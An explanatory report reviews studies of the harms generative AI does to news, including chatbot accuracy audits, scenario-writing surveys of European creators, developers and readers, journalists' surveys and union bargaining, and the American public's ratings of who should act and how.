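# What creators, developers and readers propose against the harms of generative AI in news, and how it compares with law

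## What harm can generative AI do to the news, and whose answers are at issue?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned from existing material. The most familiar kind is chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write answers to whatever a user types. Generative AI now affects most parts of the news environment, meaning everything involved in producing, distributing and consuming news, and it can introduce false, shallow or untraceable material. Governments, publishers, technology companies and ordinary readers have all proposed ways to prevent or reduce that harm. Researchers call these measures mitigations.

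Newsrooms use generative AI to summarise documents, help write articles and moderate online comments. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), by Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, cites a 2023 survey of news organisations by Charlie Beckett and Mira Yaseen, in which 85 percent of respondents had experimented with it. People outside journalism use it to make fakes, including deepfakes, which are realistic videos or recordings of things that real people never said or did. Social media and search platforms carry both genuine and fake items, and some search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results. Chatbots also answer questions about the news, often using news organisations' articles, so readers may never see the originals.

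Chatbot use for news is growing and reached 10 percent of respondents in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Overall trust in news was 37 percent in the same survey, its lowest since 2015, though these two figures don't show that one caused the other. In Britain, a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom found a higher share of users, according to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

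### Malice, negligence and economic pressure

Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent, and it is called disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. Generative AI can contribute to both. Software can cause harm but has no intentions, so the difference depends on the people involved. Kieslich and colleagues take this point from earlier work by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio. In a 2023 survey, they asked people across the European Union to write short stories in which generative AI damages the news, then sorted the stories by what the human characters had meant to do or had failed to think of.

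Some characters in the stories are malicious and forge videos of politicians, fabricate events, or hack a news organisation and broadcast in its name. Others are careless. In one story, a false report causes panic in global markets because the software works too fast for anyone to check the report. A third group acts under economic pressure. News organisations turn to machine-written copy to save money, colleagues start to care more about publishing first than about publishing solid work, and a writer named Alejandro has to choose between a tool he does not trust and research that will take much longer.

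There is some evidence of that pressure outside fiction. The Financial Times has said that its traffic from search fell by 25 to 30 percent. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and EBU, links this decline to chatbots and AI search summaries, which "may be" diverting readers by answering their questions before they click on anything. One newspaper's figures are not enough to support a firmer conclusion.

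The three causes call for different remedies. Requiring an editor to check machine-written copy can prevent careless errors, but it does not stop forgers, who have no editor, or help a newspaper whose readers now get its reporting second-hand. The causes also overlap. In many of the stories, a newsroom stops checking because it is short of money, so what looks like negligence began as a budget cut, which a rule against negligence would not reverse.

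### What tests of AI assistants have found

Errors in chatbots' answers are easier to count than the effects of a deepfake. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants a common set of 30 news questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", meaning opinions the assistant added that were not in the cited source.

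The BBC and EBU had the journalists rate each answer on every criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, and at least some issues in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31 percent of answers, the assistant gave no source, cited one that did not support the claim, or made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent of answers, and 14 percent lacked context that a reader needed.

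The assistants did worst on questions that concerned fast-moving events or required separating opinion from fact. When asked "Is Trump starting a trade war?", they gave answers with a significant issue other than sourcing 48 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when asked how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Gemini combined several faults in one answer when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It drew on a satirical radio segment, presented the jokes as reporting, altered a quotation and linked to an unrelated video from The Telegraph. A reader would have thought Radio France had said all this seriously. Even though nobody set out to deceive, such an answer could considerably damage the broadcaster's reputation, since 42 percent of adults in separate BBC research said they would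 trust an original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

Gemini raised the headline figure to 45 percent. It had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly over sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30 to 37 percent and together averaged about 34. The testers also told each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The raters worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content, and an outside panel might have drawn the line for "significant" elsewhere. The errors are still real, and anyone can inspect the satire case.

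The figures are also old for products that change quickly. The BBC had run a smaller test earlier, and in the BBC's set of answers the share with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results, so newer evidence has to come from other testers, who asked different questions.

Chatbots do better on plain falsehoods. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, 2026).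 Every chatbot recognised the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the thousand-year-old Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots made subtler errors, presenting outdated policies as current or describing rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Jordaan, in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026), similarly describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy.

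Propaganda also still reaches readers through chatbots. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found in September 2026 that chatbots were passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This is compatible with the NPR result, because a chatbot can reject a false story contained in a question and still rely on a propaganda outlet when answering an innocent one.

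All these tests concern answers that reach readers without an editor checking them. They provide little evidence about copy newsrooms publish after a human has read it, and none about harms that have yet to occur.

### Imagining harm before it happens

Researchers need another method for harms of that last kind. Anticipatory governance, a school of thought, holds that a society should discuss a technology once its first uses are clear but its consequences are still open, because changes are easier to make early. The idea has a practical use in Europe because the EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, refers repeatedly to "reasonably foreseeable risks", which someone has to identify.

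Scenario writing is one way to identify the harms generative AI could do to the news. People write or read short stories about a plausible future, and researchers search the stories for harms and remedies. The stories explore what could happen rather than forecast what will. Their advantage over a checklist is that they need characters with motives, so the writer must think about who would misuse a tool, who would fail to check it, and why.

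Kieslich and colleagues recruited writers in August and September 2023 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. Each participant read a short introduction to generative AI and then wrote a roughly 300-word story about a risk or negative effect for the news, set in their own society five years in the future. The researchers blocked pasting into the text box to discourage participants from having a chatbot write the story. They kept 119 of the 156 stories, after discarding 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two of four warning signs of machine writing or haste, such as a finishing time under 20 minutes.

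The writers were 35 news consumers drawn from EU residents at large, 41 content creators who had worked in journalism, communications or creative writing, and 43 technology developers who worked in information technology. The last two labels are slightly loose, since a marketing copywriter counts as a content creator and someone who maintains office networks could count as a technology developer. About nine in ten of the writers were white and about seven in ten had a degree, so the stories are a good source of ideas but don't reliably show how many Europeans hold them.

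From the stories the researchers drew ten themes and fifty specific impacts:

| Theme | Specific impacts |
|---|---|
| Well-being | addiction; damaged reputation; physical harm; mental harm |
| Labour | competition; job loss; lost revenue; changing job roles; unemployment |
| Autonomy | loss of orientation; loss of control; machine autonomy |
| Legal rights | copyright issues; legal actions; freedom of expression; lack of regulation |
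| Media quality | errors; loss of human touch; sensationalism; doubtful authenticity; bias or lack of diversity; clickbait; weaker journalistic integrity; reframing of stories; poor attribution; blurring of journalism and advertising; lack of fact-checking; poor explainability; superficiality; over-personalisation; ethical lapses; lack of accountability |
| Security | hacking; weak cybersecurity |
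| Trustworthiness | difficulty telling fact from fiction; media fatigue; mistrust; over-reliance on AI; information chaos |
| Political | fake news and misinformation; political consequences; opinion monopoly; manipulation |
| Social cohesion | polarisation; dissatisfaction; social divide; discrimination; real-world conflict |
| Education | poor literacy; loss of critical engagement |

Worries about media quality appeared in nearly every story, and job loss was among the most frequent single harms, while hacking and machine autonomy rarely came up. The list of harms mixes causes with effects. For example, a lack of fact-checking lets errors through, while polarisation mostly appears at the end of a story, after the fakes and the lay-offs. Each harm is listed because at least one person thought of it, and the researchers point out that establishing how likely or serious each one is would take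 a further study.

### Why the three groups might see what experts miss

Most earlier lists of AI harms came from literature reviews or workshops with specialists. The objection to relying on these alone is that the harms an assessment finds depend on who conducts it. Specialists understand the technology but may not know what it is like for a reader to doubt a photograph, or what clients will pay a freelance writer once AI can produce the same number of words for free.

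The stories partly support this. News consumers wrote most about well-being and whether they could trust what they read. Content creators wrote about the quality of journalism in more detail than anyone else, and technology developers brought up security. Expert assessments of language and image models had concentrated on harms to society and consumers. The stories added the financial worries and moral compromises of people who work in the media.

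Experts also see harms that the public overlooks. They routinely list the environmental harm of generative AI, but none of the 119 writers mentioned it. The instructions had pointed them towards the news, which probably explains part of the omission. Calling these the views of laypeople is also difficult. "Lay stakeholders" usually means people whom a technology affects but who have no professional link to it, and that describes the news consumers far better than the content creators or developers. A content creator who wants stronger copyright, or a developer who wants better software, may be right, but each also has a financial interest in the answer.

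After the story, every participant had to say what could reduce the harm and who should be responsible for doing it. Four answers came up most often. Regulation means binding rules enforced by a public authority or a court. Ethical guidelines are rules that newsrooms or professional bodies adopt for themselves. Public education aims to teach media literacy, the ability to find, judge and question news and its sources. Abstention means choosing not to use generative AI, either in journalism altogether or for certain tasks or subjects, such as politics or war.

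## What did content creators, developers and news consumers propose?

The 119 participants suggested much more than the four most common answers. Kieslich and colleagues sorted all the suggestions into four categories: technological approaches, collective action, legal action, and restoring journalistic quality. The last three contain twenty specific remedies, from lawsuits to new fact-checking jobs.

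### How the survey asked about remedies

News consumers, content creators and developers each had to write stories about a character from their own group. The researchers added this rule after a trial run with 30 people in the Netherlands, who had trouble imagining characters whose lives they did not know. The introduction that participants read listed inaccuracy, poor attribution and bias among the limits of generative AI.

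Participants received £11, and the researchers promised another £2 for the best tenth of the stories, which they judged on creativity, detail, believability and plausibility. People could write in English or their native language, and the researchers used DeepL to translate the stories that weren't in English. Each group wrote 52 of the original 156 stories. News consumers ended up as the smallest group because they wrote 12 of the 20 off-topic stories.

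The question about remedies required an answer of at least 50 words, and participants could assign responsibility to one of their characters or to any outside person or organisation. Participants came up with remedies themselves rather than choosing from a list, so leaving out regulation did not necessarily mean rejecting it. Another question asked whether a legal duty to label AI-made content would change the story, and most participants expected it to help at least partly.

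The researchers then coded the text by sorting passages under short descriptive headings. Two of them separately coded 30 stories, ten per group, and merged their headings into one scheme. One of the two then coded the remaining stories, adding headings for new ideas, and the whole team settled the final scheme over three long meetings. This method is reasonable for finding out which ideas people have but weaker for measuring how common those ideas are, because one person made most of the judgements and the researchers did not report how often a second coder agreed.

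### Four families of remedy

Many participants wrote a remedy into the story itself, although the instructions had asked only for a harm. It often came through a well-meaning character, such as an investigative journalist who fights a wave of fakes. The researchers recorded which remedies appeared in the stories, which appeared in the answers to the later question, and which appeared in both:

| Family | In both stories and answers | Only in the stories | Only in the answers |
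|---|---|---|---|
| Technological approaches | (no sub-types) | | |
| Collective action | public attention; public deliberation; public education | protest and social movements | |
| Legal action | regulation; lawsuits | | independent oversight; copyright protection; shifting the distribution of power; bans in certain areas of use; restricted access |
| Restoring journalistic quality | responsible use and ethical guidelines; return to traditional journalism; human oversight and fact-checking; accountability; diversity; collaboration | | transparency; training; new specialised jobs |

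Technological approaches try to correct the software or catch its errors. Participants suggested patches, rigorous testing, models that correct themselves, automatic fact-checkers, scanners for fake news, filters for hateful prompts and identity checks. In one story, the makers of a program called PhotoMorph, under pressure from its victims, propose that users supply photo identification so that they can alter only pictures of themselves. That might stop a casual prankster, but a determined forger could use another program.

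In collective action, citizens organise, argue or inform one another. Protest was the most common form in the stories. When software malfunctions or fakes spread, people take to the streets and put pressure on technology companies or news organisations. In other stories, people only debated in public how generative AI should and should not be used, and some campaigns failed. Collective action also includes public education. Some participants thought readers have a duty to think critically and not to trust the news blindly.

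Legal action in the stories meant either regulation or lawsuits, for example against people who had used generative AI maliciously. Regulators mostly acted because good characters had pushed them to. In one story, the government responds to such a campaign with strict rules on algorithms, and social media slowly becomes less toxic. In another, a woman's ordeal leads to a law against downloading or screenshotting any project until customer service staff have checked it. That law seems hard to enforce, but participants were inventing laws without having to draft them.

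The largest family of proposals, with nine sub-types, aims to restore journalistic quality, and newsrooms could carry out most of them without waiting for a government. They could check facts continuously, keep a human in charge, hire a more diverse staff or work with developers. In one story, the heroine brings journalists, developers and policymakers together to write guidelines for responsible AI content. Other participants wanted to go back to journalism without generative AI. Ethan, a content creator in one story, chooses to do his own work although he knows that AI would make his life easier.

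When the researchers asked directly what could be done, participants no longer proposed protest. They suggested eight new remedies, five of them legal. This is probably because a plot needs a struggle, while a question about who is responsible leads people to name an institution. Several participants wanted an independent organisation to oversee the use of generative AI and prevent consequences such as the spread of fake news. A few wanted legal limits on how far profit-seeking corporations can push their own agenda. Others asked for transparency, either through labels or watermarks on AI-made content or through a clear account of the data that went into the software.

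### The four most common answers

Kieslich and colleagues name regulation, ethical guidelines, public education and abstention as the most common answers to the direct question, but they give no counts. Readers therefore can't tell whether regulation led by a wide margin or how many participants wanted to give up the technology. The researchers also give no tally of whom participants held responsible, although the question asked about this.

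Three of the four answers each fit into one of the four families. Regulation is a legal remedy, ethical guidelines belong to journalistic quality, and public education belongs to collective action. Abstention falls under two families, depending on who decides. A newsroom that chooses to give up generative AI is returning to traditional journalism, while a state that forbids newsrooms to use it is restricting an area of use by law. The two have very different consequences, since a newsroom can reverse its own decision the following week and does not bind its competitors.

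None of the four proposals is a technical fix, even though technology developers were the largest group in the sample. Participants seem to have thought of software fixes when making up a plot, and of rules and schools when they had to say what should happen. Their answers as a whole also called for combining measures, so the four proposals are better understood as parts of a package than as rivals.

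### Three unusual ideas

Some participants made proposals that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody was discussing in the debate over the EU's AI Act. One was to restrict generative AI to vetted personnel. This is among the few proposals aimed directly at malicious users, who aren't bound by a newsroom's ethics code. It requires controlling who can obtain the software, which is difficult when anyone can download a capable model and run it privately.

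Another proposal was to keep generative AI out of particular kinds of journalism, such as coverage of politics or war. Such a rule is easy to understand and covers subjects where a mistake can do great damage. But editors would still have to decide what counts as political, and the rule would not stop people outside journalism from making political fakes.

One developer proposed an organisation of company and civil society representatives that would set a standard for how AI technology should behave and try to remove bias and discrimination as far as possible. In the passage the researchers quote, the developer did not say whether companies would have to follow the standard or what would happen to one that refused, so it is unclear whether the body would regulate companies or only be a forum for discussion.

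### From harm to remedy in one story

One content creator wrote a story about a character named Emily that describes both a harm and a response to it. In the story, news organisations rely more and more on machine-written articles to save money. Outlets that still check their facts cannot match the speed of the new competition. In-depth investigations and diverse perspectives become rare, and the software amplifies biased accounts, which further polarises society.

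Emily joins other worried content creators to warn the public. They make videos and articles about the erosion of journalistic integrity, and talk to news consumers about critical thinking and media literacy.

Emily's campaign is aimed at readers, but the harm began with publishers' budgets. Readers who became more critical might abandon a newspaper that prints shallow machine-written copy, which would give its owners a reason to hire reporters again. But those readers would have to notice the difference and then pay for something better. The campaign itself would not make reporting cheaper or bring in money, and the same is true of most of the twenty remedies. Only copyright protection could plausibly become a substantial source of income for writers and publishers, and it was not among the four most common answers.

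### How the three groups differed

Technology developers wrote about technical fixes far more than the other groups did, and some explained in detail how their proposed tools would work. They were also the keenest on collaboration between developers and journalists. Content creators put the most emphasis on copyright, both in the material companies use to train their software and in what the software produces. All three groups brought up legal action in general about equally often in their stories, and all three proposed collective action.

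The survey's design accounts for part of this pattern, which could otherwise be read as each group trusting the tools of its own trade. Developers were instructed to make a developer the main character, and a story about a developer is likely to end with some software. News consumers might also have written about patches if given the same instruction. The emphasis on copyright is harder to explain by the design, because it emerged in the direct answers, where participants could name any remedy. In the stories, the researchers recorded copyright problems as a harm only among news consumers, one of whom wrote about an illustrator who discovers his drawing in an AI-made image. Content creators raised copyright when asked directly what to do.

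The broad agreement on legal action is more informative than the differences, since it held across groups with different interests and different main characters. But the groups may not agree on which laws they want. Legal action could mean a copyright rule that gets illustrators paid or a safety rule that binds software companies, and a developer who supports one might well oppose the other.

### How far the answers reach

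The participants were mostly white and well educated, and all said they spoke fluent English, which the researchers required. The researchers recruited equally from richer, middling and poorer EU countries, but 26 of the 119 writers lived in Poland and 20 in Portugal, while many countries had one or two and some had none. Where people live can affect what they worry about, and Polish participants, for instance, connected disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine. With so few people per country, the researchers could not compare countries systematically.

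A further problem is that the 2023 results do not separate the marketers among the content creators from the journalists. *From experimentation to integration* (Contreras-Espinosa, Salvador-Mata and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 797 media and communication professionals in eight European countries and found that marketers had taken up AI more than others, while journalists and educators used it least. Use is not the same as opinion, but a marketer who works with ChatGPT every day may well want different rules from a reporter who avoids it.

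Participants also wrote in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when the AI Act was still a draft and many of them could only guess how newsrooms would use the technology. Journalists questioned since then have had more experience with it. The newer surveys can test parts of the 2023 pattern but cannot replace it, because none of them repeats the scenario exercise.

### What journalists have asked for since

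Journalists still call for regulation. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2025) surveyed 221 alumni of its training courses in late 2024, mainly in the Global South and emerging economies. An editor in Mexico wanted regulation to prevent unethical practices, and a social media specialist in Brazil wanted laws that would cover influencers and blogs too. One manager suggested accrediting media houses for their use of AI. This resembles the 2023 idea of vetted access, but accreditation would reward approved users without excluding the rest. The Foundation gives no figure for how many respondents wanted regulation. Only 19.7 percent knew of any legal guidelines on AI in their own country. The others did not, either because none existed or because nobody had told them.

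Many journalists also have reason to be wary of the authorities who would write the rules. In late 2024, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, surveyed more than 430 journalists in over 60 countries. According to its report, *What It Means to Do Journalism in the Age of AI*, half had experienced direct government overreach in the previous year, and more than three quarters thought it inappropriate for a government to define journalism or journalists. Journalists can hold that view and still want AI regulation, since a law can bind software companies without touching newsrooms. But a law that exempts journalists, or gives them special access to a tool, has to define who counts as a journalist. The 2023 participants all lived in the EU, and regulation may sound more threatening to reporters whose governments already harass the press.

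The content creators' concern with copyright has persisted. The European Federation of Journalists' *Study on AI and work in the media sector* (2026) reports on a late-2025 survey of journalists and of 30 journalists' unions in 19 European countries. Sixty percent of the unions were very concerned about intellectual property, and the same share were very concerned about deepfakes and misinformation. The two kinds of support they wanted most were legal guidance on copyright, data use and algorithmic transparency, which 87.5 percent wanted, and clear information about how the media use AI. Every kind of support that the Federation reports on had the backing of more than half the unions, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The sample of unions is also small, and some seem to have skipped the question, since 87.5 percent of 30 is not a whole number.

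The European Federation of Journalists has taken the same position in public. In *EFJ welcomes European Parliament's call for an EU regulatory framework* (2026), it complained that AI companies had been using journalists' work without asking for consent, paying for it or disclosing how they use it. Protecting authors' income is part of a union's job, but individual content creators had expressed the same priority in 2023.

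CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026) reviews 30 research articles and finds that journalists in many settings also want ethical guidelines and oversight. But they lack technical expertise, struggle to get agreement across an organisation, and can't write guidelines as fast as the technology changes. Dutch journalists interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (2025) often described their newsrooms' guidelines as "living documents" that they revise as they learn more.

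Proposals for education have shifted their focus from the public to journalists. The 2023 participants mainly wanted to educate the public, and only a few mentioned training for people who work in the media. In the European Federation of Journalists survey, 64.5 percent of journalists wanted training or workshops on AI tools for themselves, and three quarters of the unions wanted training programmes. In Britain, only 32 percent of journalists said their main outlet offered AI training, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey of 1,004 journalists from late 2024. Demand for training may have grown because people who have to use a tool at work tend to discover how little they know about it. The difference in samples may also explain the shift, since most of the 2023 participants did not work in newsrooms.

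### Bargaining, a remedy missing from the 2023 list

Job loss was one of the most frequent harms in the 2023 stories, yet none of the twenty remedies is a union contract. In the European Federation of Journalists survey, three quarters of the unions wanted frameworks for collective bargaining over AI, and 62.5 percent wanted model contract clauses. Such clauses are already in use in the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, based on interviews with union representatives in three countries, describes contracts that forbid employers from replacing staff with AI or that raise severance pay when AI causes a layoff. Others require managers to give notice and negotiate before AI meaningfully changes people's duties.

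The notice clause at the news company Politico got an early test after managers used AI to write coverage of the Democratic National Convention and separately introduced a tool that generated reports automatically. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that they had not given the union sufficient notice. According to Aspen Digital, Politico had shut down both products by May 2026 but called this a business decision, so it is unclear how much the ruling contributed. In April 2026 about 150 journalists and media workers at the investigative newsroom ProPublica walked out, with AI as a central issue. They were arguing more about who decides how to use AI in journalism than about whether it belongs there.

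Bargaining gives journalists a say without waiting for legislation, but it protects them unevenly. The newspaper company McClatchy introduced a tool that rewrites reporters' stories for particular audiences and keeps the reporters' names on them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that whether and how an article discloses the tool depends on whether the newsroom has a union and what its contract requires. A director of the national journalists' union in the Philippines told the Reuters Institute that it could only issue statements and make recommendations, because bargaining power lies with the few unions inside individual companies. In Greece, by contrast, the journalists' federation launched a code of ethics in 2025 that all five of its unions have adopted, and is now discussing protections with media owners. Contracts also primarily serve the people who sign them, so readers gain from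 a clause on accuracy or disclosure, but not obviously from one on severance pay.

### Dislike without abstention

Journalists' behaviour departs most clearly from the 2023 answers when it comes to abstaining from AI. In the British survey, 62 percent of journalists called AI a large or very large threat to journalism and only 15 percent saw an equally large opportunity, but just 16 percent had never used it for a journalistic task. That survey counted older kinds of automation as AI, so it overstates the use of generative AI. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation survey, 81.7 percent of respondents used AI in their work. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that about a fifth of journalists in a 2026 survey by the public relations software company Cision said they did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier.

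In a 2026 survey of newsrooms in 86 countries, 52 percent still named cultural resistance or scepticism as an obstacle to wider use of AI, according to *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026). The wording presents resistance as an obstacle to overcome, though some of the people resisting would call it good judgement.

Few working journalists now seem to want to give up AI completely. Instead, they accept it for some tasks and reject it for others. The union representatives who spoke to the Reuters Institute broadly accepted AI for transcription, translation and summaries of large datasets, but objected when managers used it to automate creative and journalistic work. Mattis and de Vreese (2025), in *Breaking the News?*, find the same worry across many studies of journalists, who fear that automating their profession's core tasks would weaken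 its authority. The 2023 participants who wanted partial abstention had focused on subjects rather than tasks, and wanted to keep AI out of coverage of politics and war. Under a task-based rule, journalists could use software to transcribe an interview with a minister but not to write the article about it.

Some people also avoid AI only for now. A reporter in Brazil told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that AI could help with daily work, but said they avoided it as much as possible while it was unregulated.

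## Whom does the public hold responsible, and what does it put first?

Most of the Europeans who wrote stories in 2023 worked in the media or in information technology. To learn what lay stakeholders would ask for, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans recruited through Prolific for *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*. One survey collected proposals, and a second measured support for each proposal.

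### How the researchers collected and rated proposals

The researchers narrowed the fifty harms from the European study to ten. They ranked the harms using scores from an earlier study, with severity weighted at 40 percent and plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups at 20 percent each. A team member with regulatory expertise then replaced three of the top ten with harms that policy seemed more likely to reduce. The final list was loss of control over AI, unemployment, loss of credibility, bias or lack of diversity, lack of fact-checking, sensationalism, fake news, political manipulation, over-reliance on AI, and addiction.

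In the first survey, 40 people read stories about these harms. OpenAI's model GPT-4 had written the stories for Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024). The prompt asked for stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, that offered no solutions. The researchers chose machine-written stories because people tend to mix several harms in one plot. Each participant read three stories and, after each, named four actors and said what each should do.

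That produced about 480 suggestions. The researchers merged similar ones, counting "Congress" as government and editors as news publishers, and dropped those that no policy could bring about, such as families discussing the news together. This left 228 stakeholder-action pairs, each a proposal naming one of 12 kinds of actor and one of 41 kinds of action.

In the second survey, 86 other people read the same stories and rated a random selection of the proposals. They scored their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7 and rated its priority as low, medium or high, which the researchers converted to 1, 2 or 3. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the agreement scores, which is larger when people disagree more with one another, and treated anything above 1.5 as low consensus.

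Each proposal received only about 16 ratings on average, so small differences between their ratings mean little. Neither sample represents the American public, and the researchers assumed without checking that participants had no professional link to the technology.

### Many ideas for government, but publishers first

Government appeared in more proposals than any other actor. But when the researchers took the five highest-priority proposals for each harm, 50 in all, news publishers had the most and government came fourth:

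| Actor | Share of the 228 proposals | Share of the 50 top-priority proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |
| Social media companies | 6% | 8% |

The two columns measure different things. The first counts distinct proposals after merging, so an idea that ten people had counts once. A government can fine, tax, subsidise, license and forbid, so people can suggest many different things for it to do even if they don't think it is mainly responsible.

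Government also scored badly because of what people wanted it to do. More than a third of the proposals for government action would ban, limit or outlaw something, and these mostly got low ratings. Other government proposals did well. In the list on political manipulation, requiring technology companies and publishers to check facts scored 6.33 out of 7 for agreement, and regulating news companies' use of AI scored 6.25. Of the five government proposals that reached the top-priority lists, three would punish wrongdoers, one would financially support people who lose their jobs to AI, and one would require human oversight in news.

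Responsibility also depended on the harm. Technology companies were responsible in half of the proposals on credibility, while public health officials and schools featured heavily in those on addiction. Unions appeared only under unemployment, where a proposal that they force employers to handle AI layoffs fairly had the second-highest priority. That proposal resembles collective bargaining, which was missing from the European list of remedies.

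### Fact-checking, transparency and education

Checking facts or ensuring accuracy was the most common action in the first survey, at 12 percent of proposals. Teaching digital literacy followed at 9 percent, then transparency and bans at 7 percent each, and limits on AI in news writing at 6 percent.

Fact-checking was even more prominent in the ratings, where it made up 28 percent of the top-priority proposals. Nearly two thirds of these fact-checking proposals gave the task to news publishers. For seven of the ten harms, the highest-priority proposal was for publishers to check facts or employ people to do so. Agreement was almost unanimous in the list on fake news, where the proposal that publishers check every story scored 6.91.

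The study's design probably favored fact-checking. One of the ten harms was a lack of fact-checking, and checking is the obvious answer to a story in which false reports spread unopposed. Raters also did not have to consider the cost. Barnett and colleagues themselves describe employing more fact-checkers and automating their work as implausible because of limited resources or technical limitations.

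Transparency and education tied for second place. Transparency mostly meant labelling AI-made content or explaining why a model gives a particular answer. Half of the top-priority transparency proposals made publishers responsible for it. Participants in the first survey had suggested nine kinds of actor to take responsibility for education, from technology companies to charities, but raters clearly preferred schools.

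Some popular proposals came from very few people. In the first survey, only one person suggested that technology companies should obtain users' consent before training personalisation algorithms, yet the proposal scored 6.24 for agreement and was among the top priorities for loss of control. It would have looked marginal in a count of suggestions alone, the kind of evidence the European survey offers.

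### Who should deal with fake news

Participants wanted technology companies and news publishers to prevent the creation of fake news, and social media companies to stop its spread. They saw government's main task as punishing people who create or spread fake news and those who build technology that can generate it.

Raters were much more supportive of legal action against people who intentionally spread fake news than of a ban on releasing models capable of generating it. Legal action had a high priority, 2.71 out of 3, but agreement averaged 5.53 with a standard deviation of 2.29. Agreement with the ban averaged only 4.17, and its standard deviation of 2.72 was the largest in the study. Almost any capable language model can write a false story, so a literal version of that law would prohibit most chatbots.

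Barnett and colleagues warn that penalties for false information could lead to mass censorship, with the party in power deciding what is false. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reused the proposals to simulate policy packages, and at least one of the study's experts judged that legal action against news organisations that spread fake news was unworkable.

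### Why did bans do so badly?

Giving up generative AI was one of the four most common answers in Europe, but "ban" and "limit" were the most common words in the lowest-rated American proposals. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found more pessimists than optimists about AI's effect on news media, so enthusiasm for AI in the news does not explain the low ratings.

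Part of the answer is that raters cared who would impose the restriction. The list on fake news contained several versions of the same idea:

| Proposal | Priority (1–3) | Agreement (1–7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News publishers should moderate their use of AI | 2.90 | 6.90 | 0.31 |
| News publishers should limit their use of AI | 2.31 | 5.69 | 1.74 |
| Government should limit the use of AI in news | 2.21 | 4.29 | 2.52 |
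| Government should ban AI in journalism | 2.08 | 3.85 | 2.34 |

"Moderate" is vague enough for nearly anyone to support. But limits that publishers set for themselves also did reasonably well. They appeared in six of the ten lists and scored between 5.5 and 5.8 for agreement, close to the average of 5.65 for all proposals. A government ban on AI in journalism appeared in three lists and scored between 3.85 and 4.35, near the middle of the scale. The standard deviations were above 2, so opinion was split, and many raters supported a ban.

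The same pattern appears for politics, a subject that some Europeans wanted to keep free of AI. Raters liked technology companies limiting the use of their models in news and politics, scoring it 6.09, but gave a law against AI-written political news 3.75. Respondents to the European survey who wanted AI kept out of politics could have meant a voluntary or a legal restriction, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

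Some of the least popular restrictions had nothing to do with newsrooms. Halting the development of new AI systems scored as low as 3.18, age limits 3.31, and limiting access to AI models 3.41 in the fake news list. These restrictions could affect the raters' own use of chatbots. Requiring newsrooms that use AI to hold a licence scored higher, at 5.75, although it too would restrict access.

#### Country

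Barnett and colleagues suggest that people opposed regulation and limits because the study was set in the United States, which relies more on companies to regulate themselves. They point to European surveys in which people were less reluctant to choose regulation, but the one they cite was about remote biometric identification, not news.

Larger surveys only weakly support this explanation. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 70 percent of about 48,000 people in 47 countries said AI regulation was needed. The American summary (KPMG, 2025) puts the US figure at 72 percent and reports that 85 percent of Americans want laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely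 or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

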